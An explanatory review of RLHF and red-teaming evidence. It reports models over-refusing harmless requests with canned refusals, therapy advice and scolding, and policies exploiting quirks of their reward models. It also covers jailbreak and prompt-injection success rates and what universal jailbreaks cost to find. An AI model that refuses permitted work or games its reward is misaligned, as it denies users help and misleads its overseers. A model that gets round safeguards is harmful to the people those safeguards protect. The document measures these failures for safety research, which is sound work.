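# How well RLHF constrains language models: the evidence from red teaming

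## What RLHF trains and what red teaming measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines requests for harmful help. In red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave in order to find and measure its failures. Developers then use these conversations to train the next model.

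Red teaming tests how well a model's trained refusals hold when someone tries to get around them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. But the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, records a broadly effective attack on every system the institute had examined. These findings can both be true because they concern different models and count different things.

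### From human choices to a reward

Training starts with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic turned such models into assistants. Anthropic first trained the model to behave as if it had just read example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rest of the training relied on comparisons between responses.

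Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In others they tried to provoke harm and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers treated as the worse of the pair. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. These comparisons, on which the rest of the training depends, are noisy. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and when Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

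The next step fits a preference model to these choices. This is a second language model that reads a conversation and an answer and returns a single number, r. Its training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers predicts which one people would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so a single score means nothing by itself. Bai and colleagues found that these predicted percentages matched people's choices very closely when the preference model was trained on helpfulness alone, and slightly understated the model's accuracy when the red-teaming data was mixed in. Good answers were harder to tell apart than poor ones. The project's last preference model picked the human favourite in 74% of pairs from the earliest data, but only 67% from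 the later and better assistants.

Reinforcement learning then puts the preference model to work. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The preference model scores that answer, and an optimisation algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The total reward has two terms:

total reward = r − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

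KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Subtracting it discourages the policy from drifting towards strange text that scores well. Bai and colleagues set λ at only 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point difference would shift a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. The researchers suspected the penalty might be entirely unnecessary.

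Neither formula has a term for refusal. A policy learns to refuse because the preference model scores refusals well on the kinds of prompt that red teamers wrote, so it can learn when to refuse only as accurately as that model scores. In one example from Bai and colleagues, the preference models strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections over an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate preference model to each half, and trained policies against one while checking them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit its quirks.

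Reinforcement learning raises the expected score over the prompts that the developer supplies, while an attacker looks for a single prompt on which the score is terrible. Here the developer supplied 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and another 369,000 written by a language model. Bai and colleagues saw "no good reason" to use the raw preference score as the reward and thought that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst answers, but they kept the raw score for simplicity.

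### What counts as a successful attack

Ganguli and colleagues define red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or with automated methods, and then updating the model to avoid them. Many later studies only do the probing. They usually look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. How wide the range must be is a matter of convention. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking.

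The victim of prompt injection is the user of an AI agent. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read while working for that user, such as an email it has been asked to summarise.

The most common measure in this literature is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge (a person or, more often, another program) counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually give the share of forbidden requests that an attacker got answered, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) include the number of tries in the name of the measure. ASR@1 is the expected share of requests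 answered on a single attempt, and ASR@N is the share answered on at least one of N attempts.

Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1% and N at 392, that is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues' method had 392 sampled answers to choose from for each request and the rival had only one, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

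Repeated attempts do not always raise the success rate this much, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose two models each give way on 1% of single attempts. The first gives way 1% of the time on every request, so 392 attempts at each request will get answers to nearly all of them. The second always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest, so its rate stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries. Real models fall between these extremes, so a ranking based on single attempts can reverse as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues found that one attack method against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini trailed another after one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

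Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports the results of one prompt-injection test both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on and no outside protection, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the same success rate would have produced at least one success in about 27 of them, so the successes were concentrated in a weaker minority. Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone typing into a chat window can easily try again, whereas someone who plants text on a web page seldom knows the target system and risks detection with repeated attempts.

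Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates can differ between models. If a judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, a true success rate of a will be measured on average as t × a + f × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge mostly misses successes on one model and mostly flags failures on the other, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), shows that such errors occur in practice. Its evaluator missed 21 of the 85 answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that human reviewers counted as positives. The prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly forbidden political prompts from one benchmark and judged that answering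 only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Some testers measure the effort needed to find a working attack instead of its success rate. The UK AI Security Institute measures expert time. Its testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system and over 7 hours for another released six months later. The finished attacks worked about equally well, so success rates would not have shown this difference. However, the time needed also depends on who is attacking and on what is already public. The 10-minute attack, for example, reused a known vulnerability.

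FAR.AI measures in dollars how much it costs to find a jailbreak. Developing an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58 with its automated toolkit. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either model would cost more than $14,000 with this search method. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and the technical report explains that dividing total spending by the number found can greatly understate the cost of the first, because a hundred successes may be variants of the same trick. The reported prices are also for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

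### Three meanings of "scale"

Whether RLHF constrains models better at larger scale depends on what is being scaled. Ganguli and colleagues varied the parameter count, comparing three sizes of each type of model. The comparison is clean, but outsiders can rarely repeat it on current commercial systems because developers seldom publish parameter counts.

Later studies tend to use general capability, meaning performance on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, instead of model size. Size and capability are related, but a newer model can be both smaller and more capable than an older one. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with their resistance in a public attack competition and found almost no relationship. Differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength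 of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into them.

The remaining sense of the word is effort. A developer can collect more red-teaming data or train on it for longer, and an attacker can make more attempts or spend more hours. In released models, all of these tend to change together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but Astra is also a much more capable model, and the comparison cannot separate the two influences.

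### What "RLHF-trained" covers in 2026

In 2022, RLHF referred to a fairly definite recipe. Developers trained a preference model on human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against the preference model's score. They have since added to every part of this recipe. With AI feedback, a language model does some of the comparing, usually guided by a list of written principles. Anthropic now uses its later training to teach its models the values set out in a document it calls a constitution, although it still pays people to choose between answers and to attack its models. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. Much of the reinforcement learning in current models rewards correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, with no human preference involved.

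Developers have also expanded protections outside the model. OpenAI says it addresses misuse through trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the running system, and later detection of abusive accounts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical parameters. Fable, the general release, blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks that Mythos permits for vetted users. An attacker could get different results from the two products on the same request, and none of the difference would come from RLHF.

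An attack on a 2026 product therefore tests RLHF together with other training and safeguards. Developers sometimes run the same test with and without one of these parts. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, adding a separate detector for injected instructions reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4. Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models. In 2022 that name meant a model that had received RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone; the company now uses it for a version with reduced harmlessness training. When asked to run a simulated campaign of political manipulation on social media, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 began the task, while the finished model refused. This shows that harmlessness training as a whole changes how the model responds to an undisguised request,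 but not how much of the change came from human comparisons and how much from everything developers have added since.

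## Training experiments on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

A finished product in 2026 combines so many kinds of training that testers can rarely tell what each one contributed. In 2022, Bai and colleagues studied a simpler case. They used the same pretrained networks and the same kind of reinforcement learning, and varied the human comparisons used to train the preference model. Alongside the helpful-only models, they trained HH models, which learned from comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the difference in behaviour between the two therefore comes from the harmlessness data, and how Anthropic collected those data mattered a good deal.

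### Two labelling tasks

The helpfulness and red-teaming tasks looked nearly the same on screen, and in both, the conversation continued from the reply the worker picked. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse because workers picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic wanted workers to be able to "fully trick and exploit" the models because it was also studying harmful behaviour for its own sake.

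The company collected comparisons from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial assistant with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Rejection sampling means drawing several replies, usually 16 here, and showing the one a preference model scores highest. As the assistants improved, the new data came almost entirely from the helpfulness task. Nearly everything the preference models learned about harm came from replies by the project's first and weakest assistant.

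Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers threw out the pairs with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. A choice between a mildly rude reply and a polite one therefore had as much influence on training as a choice between instructions for a crime and a refusal.

### Training on one quality and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the training data in steps of ten percentage points, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, and always used 42,000 comparisons so that only the mixture changed. Then they tested each model on new comparisons of both kinds and counted how often it gave the higher score to the reply that workers had judged better.

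Preference models trained on only helpfulness data or only harmlessness data scored far below the 50% expected from chance when tested on the other kind. They must therefore have learned a rule that favors the wrong reply more often than the right one. Training on helpfulness data leads a preference model to reward replies that do what the user asks, but on red-teaming prompts, workers often marked those replies as more harmful. A model trained on harmlessness data learns to reward caution, which is seldom the most useful response to an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

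Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this. Larger preference models were more accurate on both kinds at once, and their accuracy depended less on the exact proportions. The researchers also kept the data fixed but made errors on harmlessness comparisons count up to ten times as much as errors on helpfulness comparisons. Going from equal to tenfold weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. The researchers suggest that a preference model may sort each conversation as ordinary or harmful and then apply the matching standard. A larger model would make fewer sorting mistakes.

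Other skills did not conflict in this way. Large preference models trained on both the HH data and human comparisons of text summaries did as well on each as models trained on that one alone. RLHF also slightly improved the programming of large models that had already trained on Python code, although the human feedback contained almost no code. On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did as well or better after HH training, while small models got worse. At these larger sizes, then, harmlessness training conflicted with helpfulness as the workers judged it but did not make the models less able.

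### How people rated the trained assistants

To compare finished assistants, workers chatted with two of them at once and picked one reply at each turn. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. Workers gave separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

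Raters found the models trained to be both helpful and harmless somewhat less helpful than the helpful-only models, but much harder to provoke into harmful replies. Both kinds were much more helpful than the assistant Anthropic started from.

How much harmlessness training reduced helpfulness depended on what people asked, and it caused no visible reduction on easy prompts. Anthropic also hired professional writers to write exemplary conversations, and had crowdworkers compare the writers' replies with those of the two assistants. Workers preferred the HH model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time and the helpful-only model's only 51% of the time, which reverses the usual order. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the writers' prompts, many of which struck them as "softball questions".

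### Why the models learned to refuse too much

Earlier in the project, many of the RLHF models responded to any displeasure from a user by recommending therapy or professional help, in much the same words each time. This is a form of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Later benchmarks were designed to measure over-refusal.

To find the cause, the researchers tracked the policy's scores on helpfulness and red-teaming prompts separately during training. They compared both with the scores the same preference model gave to the human comparison data. The policy's scores stayed within the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts, but on red-teaming prompts they rose into the extreme upper tail, where the preference model had very few training examples. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and probably left helpfulness under-trained.

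Their explanation is that refusing is much easier to learn than helping. A policy can earn a very good harmlessness score by recognising a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that." To earn a good helpfulness score, it has to write useful answers to questions about anything from cooking to contract law.

Another of their experiments shows how easily a model can recognize red-teaming prompts. The researchers measured how far a prompt's internal representation in the model lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. They reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen red-teaming prompt looks more unusual than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt. The best detector reached about 0.85 without having seen any red-teaming prompts. With only ten examples, the figure rose to 0.94 for the largest model, and even the 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86. Much of the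 difference is visible in vocabulary alone. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit of the public version of these data, found that the helpfulness conversations were full of words about food, while slurs and terms for crimes were characteristic of the red-teaming conversations. A policy that refuses anything even slightly suspicious will therefore earn most of the harmlessness reward.

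A policy can also keep collecting reward after its answers have stopped improving, as the test with two separately trained preference models showed. Bai and colleagues repeated the test across all seven sizes and found that larger preference models were more robust. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. The test probably understates the problem, since two preference models trained on halves of the same data can share the same errors. It also did not separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so it shows how a policy can exploit its reward in general but does not prove that this caused the therapy advice.

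Anthropic's immediate remedy was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This partly solved the problem but left less of the training for reducing harm. The final model got no better during training at identifying the less harmful reply in the workers' comparisons, and the researchers suspected the extra helpfulness prompts were the reason.

### What choosing the worse reply left out

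Collecting more red-teaming data of the same kind would not have helped much, because the conversations continue from the more harmful reply. Suppose a worker asks for help with a burglary and sees one reply that gives advice and another that declines. The worker picks the advice, so by the second turn the assistant has already helped, and both of its next replies follow from that advice. The refusal counts as the better reply in the data, but the data don't show how a conversation might have continued after a good refusal.

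Bai and colleagues describe the missing behaviour as that of a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. The models could learn from the data what to avoid, but almost nothing about what to do instead. The researchers recommended that others ask workers to choose the best reply, even while red teaming. In early trials of this approach, however, workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harm and then reward the least harmful reply, which led to labelling errors.

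Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the red-teaming pairs, a tenth of the total, and classified the reply that counted as more harmless in each. Only 11.8% of these replies were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the assistant produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. The remaining 43.7% were still harmful and counted as better only because the other reply was worse.

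The audit team did the classifying themselves and accepted the workers' own ideas of what was harmful. The comparisons still have some value despite the team's figures, because a preference model learns from differences and can learn something true from a choice between a very harmful reply and a slightly harmful one. But a model that learns mostly from such pairs has little basis for telling a thoughtful refusal from a useless one, and if workers regularly choose nonsense over abuse, it may learn to score nonsense well. The dataset is also widely used outside Anthropic. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports more than 28,000 downloads a month and over 500 public reward models trained on the data.

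### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic published its own answer to the problem, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The method kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a language model's judgments, based on a short list of written principles.

The method begins with supervised training. A helpful-only model answers a red-teaming prompt, usually badly. The researchers then ask the same model to criticise its answer using one of 16 principles, picked at random, and to rewrite it. They do this four times for each prompt. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first suggests an app, but its revised answer advises against the idea because it invades the neighbour's privacy. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The revised answers usually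 decline the request and explain why, and the earlier data lacked such examples.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the newly trained model writes two answers to each of 182,831 red-teaming prompts, and another language model uses a principle to pick the less harmful answer. A preference model learns from these choices and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the training is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

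Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than HH models of similar helpfulness, and the researchers found them "virtually never evasive". The comparison favours the new method, however, because it judged the HH models by a standard they had not been trained to meet. The HH models had learned from workers who marked the more harmful of two replies, so a curt refusal was a safe way to score well. In the new test, when two replies were equally harmless, raters were told to prefer the one that engaged with the request and explained its objection.

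Under the new instructions, the HH model's harmlessness rating fell during the later part of its training. Over the same training, its replies to 64 selected prompts became steadily less harmful according to an automated score. The researchers suspect that the model was growing more evasive and that raters were marking it down for this. The gap in harmlessness between helpful-only and HH models was also much smaller than in the earlier study. The researchers attribute this mainly to the new instructions too, although they had also switched to a different company's workers. The apparent severity of the conflict therefore depends partly on what raters count as harmless.

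Over-optimisation also occurred when an AI labeller replaced human ones. When Bai and colleagues trained a Constitutional AI model for too long, it scolded users or added the same comforting phrases to most of its replies to red teamers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", much like the earlier therapy advice. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. They also capped the AI labeller's confidence at 60% for judgments it had reasoned through step by step, because near-certain labels made the trained model's replies more extreme.

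### Keeping the two judgments apart

Constitutional AI still combined helpfulness and harmlessness into a single score. This creates another problem, because the preference model learns from mixed comparisons with no record of whether the worker was judging helpfulness or harmlessness in each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that such a model ranks each answer by the average probability that it would beat the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

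In a hypothetical dataset, 70% of comparisons are about helpfulness and 30% are about harm. A complete but dangerous answer beats a refusal in 90% of the helpfulness comparisons and 5% of the harm comparisons. The dangerous answer therefore wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5% of all comparisons, so it gets the higher score. The score depends on how often the answer wins, regardless of how much damage it could do.

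The conflict is milder in real data because the prompt usually shows whether helpfulness or harmlessness is the objective. Requests for recipes, for example, rarely resemble requests for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak can remove that clue by disguising a harmful request as an ordinary one. *Distributional Preference Learning* trained preference models on Anthropic's data and tested them on pairs of replies to known jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher for 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. A policy trained against the combined model would therefore be rewarded for complying with about a quarter of these jailbreaks, though these figures are not success rates against a finished assistant.

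To fix this, the researchers had the preference model predict a range of possible scores for each reply, and penalised replies with a wide range. In one version, this cut the share of prompts on which the harmful reply scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Some of the weakness to jailbreaks therefore came from the way ordinary preference models blend helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and the researchers could remove that part without collecting new data.

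Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness when collecting human judgments. Workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm, then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the judgments made the task easier. Workers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

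From these labels the researchers trained two models. The reward model gives a number R, which is higher for more helpful replies. The cost model gives a number C, which is positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones. The policy then has a target and a limit:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The constant d sets the safety margin, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To train under this limit, the researchers used a standard technique called the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size:

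quantity to minimise = −(average R) + μ × (average C + d)

The multiplier μ is never negative. While the policy's replies are more harmful than the limit allows, μ rises and training gives harm more weight. Once the policy is within the limit, μ falls again and training can concentrate on helpfulness. Anthropic's over-cautious models were trained without this adjustment, and their reward kept favouring more caution long after their replies were harmless enough.

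Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful replies to about half of their test prompts. The share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters put the final model 364 Elo points ahead of the original on helpfulness and 238 points ahead on harmlessness. These gains do not show that the conflict had gone away, since a weak model can improve a lot on both. Better evidence about the conflict comes from a comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights favored one quality to the detriment of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged that comparison, and all the tests used single questions without follow-up.

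The researchers wanted every reply to have a cost of zero or less, but they could not guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. A model can therefore meet the limit and still give some high-cost replies, which are the ones an attacker looks for. With d at zero, for example, nine replies that cost −1 and one that costs +9 meet the limit exactly.

### The conflict inside reward models

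In June 2026 Tanwar and Atanasova used Anthropic's data to study how helpfulness and harmlessness interact within a preference model. They trained 54 small preference models, built on six language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each language model, they trained versions on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random starts each.

The tests included prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that combines questions that only sound dangerous with questions a model should refuse. Each item pairs a refusal with an answer, so guessing would be right half the time. The last column below is the simple average of the other two.

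| Training data | Correct where refusal is right | Correct where answering is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Tanwar and Atanasova stress that the mixed models often fall short of the specialised ones. On the harmlessness tests, the mixed model got right only 62% of the items that at least one specialised model had got right, and on the helpfulness tests only 57%. They read this as interference between the two aims. Judging by the table, the interference may be less serious on this kind of test, because a preference model that always favours refusal gets full marks whenever refusal is correct, and the harmlessness-only models came close to doing that. On average, neither specialised model did much better than guessing. Only the mixed models could tell the two kinds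 of question apart to any useful degree, which agrees with Anthropic's 2022 findings.

The mixed models were weak on dangerous requests. They ranked the refusal higher in 87% of pairs where the request was offensive but in only 42% where it was dangerous, while the harmlessness-only models did so in at least 95% of both kinds of pairs. Offensive requests may be easier to spot from their wording.

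The researchers also looked at individual neurons, the units whose activity carries information through the network. For each specialised model, they identified the neurons most active on its own kind of data. About half of these neurons were the same in the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with about 30% in a random selection. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model cut its accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons tied to only one aim lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most. The larger drops from the shared neurons could mean only that disabling very active neurons does a lot of damage, whatever they encode.

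The researchers also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the mixed one and checked whether the two transplants moved its accuracy in the same direction, scoring agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1. On harmlessness tests the average was −0.5, compared with about +0.4 for randomly chosen neurons. This is good evidence that the two kinds of training gave the same neurons opposing roles in judgments about harm. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, which is too close to zero to be more than weak evidence of a conflict.

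Larger models again did better, though not in every model family. Among the preference models built on the SmolLM2 family, the mixed version was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the average of the two specialised ones at 135 million parameters, 4 points less at 360 million and only 1 point less at 1.7 billion. Those built on the older GPT-2 family showed no such trend, and the largest lost the most accuracy.

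### What is inherent and what came from the data

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict partly because of what the words mean. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. If "helpful" means doing what the user asks, a fuller answer is both more helpful and more harmful, and no method of labelling can make one reply the best on both counts. Developers therefore have to decide which quality takes priority. Anthropic did this through its mix of training data, and Dai and colleagues did it by limiting the cost score, which measures harm.

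Most requests have an answer that is both useful and harmless. The difficult cases are those where the same words might come from a locksmith or a burglar. A model that cannot tell which will either help some burglars or turn away some locksmiths. Larger preference models sort requests more accurately, which would explain why mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data usually hurts their performance less. But no model can sort requests perfectly when the text does not reveal who is asking, so some of the conflict should remain at any size. Bai and colleagues also thought the tension was real and that caution might reduce performance "on the margin".

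No definition of harmlessness requires the canned refusals or the reflexive therapy advice. They earned high scores because refusing was easy, because workers had steered conversations towards the worst reply, and because the data contained few examples of anything better. Chehbouni and colleagues, who surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset, object that researchers often present such limitations as an inevitable trade-off. The later experiments partly support this objection, because new labels and new training rules made models less harmful without making them useless.

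It is still uncertain how much of the conflict came from the data, because none of these experiments changed only the labelling. Constitutional AI used a new labeller, more prompts and better pretrained models, and tested the results under new instructions. Safe RLHF combined separate labels with a new training rule and used a much smaller model. The cleanest test would be to repeat the 2022 experiment, changing only the labelling so that workers pick the best reply to a harmful request.

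## Benchmarks that count wrong refusals in both directions

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate helpfulness and harmlessness, and the ratings shifted when the instructions changed. A benchmark instead uses a fixed set of requests, each with a response its designers consider right. Many safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests and report how many the model answers, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

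Suppose a tester gives two models the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Right responses out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 40 | 158 |
| Model B | 8 | 3 | 189 |
| A model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A looks four times as safe as B by attack success rate alone, but B gives the right response far more often. A gives six fewer harmful answers but 37 more wrong refusals, so it is the better model only if a harmful answer is more than about six times as bad as a wrong refusal. Most people would set that ratio much higher than six for help with a nerve agent and much lower for a rude joke.

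The balance also depends on how often people make harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, out of 100,000 requests A would answer 2 harmful ones and wrongly refuse about 40,000 harmless ones, while B would answer 8 and wrongly refuse about 3,000. Both refusal figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because testers pick harmless questions that look suspicious and most everyday questions do not.

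Some testers still publish results that leave out wrong refusals. On December 3, 2026, Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, released a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 requests for help with hacking, fraud or invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model worked on each request five times as an agent with tools but no internet access, and an automated judge decided whether it had helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied least often, at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash most often, at 44.2%. The models should have refused all 735 requests, so the ranking cannot show whether Inkling recognises harm well or refuses many harmless requests too.

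### Harmless questions that look harmful

Over-refusal tests measure the other error, refusing safe requests. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger and colleagues, collects safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. In one configuration, Meta's Llama 2 refused questions like this as "not meaningful", while in another it answered them readily. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. This is consistent with Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that vocabulary alone separated many of the harmful conversations in Anthropic's training data from the ordinary ones.

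XSTest also includes questions that a model should refuse, so Röttger and colleagues could check for both wrong refusals and unsafe answers when they tried to correct the models' behaviour with system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The prompts changed how often the models refused, but did not consistently make them safe without also making them over-cautious.

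XSTest is now too easy to separate the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models' responses to all 450 questions, marks the benchmark as saturated. The lab also fitted a simple statistical model, which gives each language model a skill level θ and each question a difficulty z:

P(right response) = 1 / (1 + exp(z − θ))

This has the same form as the formula that turns a preference model's scores into predicted choices. On responses the lab had left out of the fit, the fitted model gave right responses a higher probability than wrong ones in about 90% of pairs. But in this kind of model, the skill level depends on how many questions a language model gets right, not which ones. A language model that refuses 20 harmless questions would be rated about as skilled as one that answers 20 harmful ones.

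*OR-Bench* (2024) automated the writing of such questions to produce them in large numbers. Its examples of questions that a model should answer range from one about Harry Potter's criminal history to a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. A shoplifter could send the shopkeeper's question word for word. People disagree about the right response to borderline questions like this, and a benchmark may record a developer's deliberate policy as an error.

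Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, points out that over-refusal tests are often separate from jailbreak tests. A model can then top one leaderboard through behavior that lowers its score on the other. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each expert-written adversarial prompt about weapons, political violence or crime with a benign prompt on the same subject. Scale Labs puts the current total at 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. Each has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the reply, so an automated grader can check what the model disclosed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low average risk score, about 14 out of 100, but the highest over-refusal score of the models tested. Testing it on the adversarial prompts alone would have missed the over-refusal.

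### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published an index that combines both errors into one score. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five component tests. Four are versions of public benchmarks: FORTRESS, OR-Bench, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

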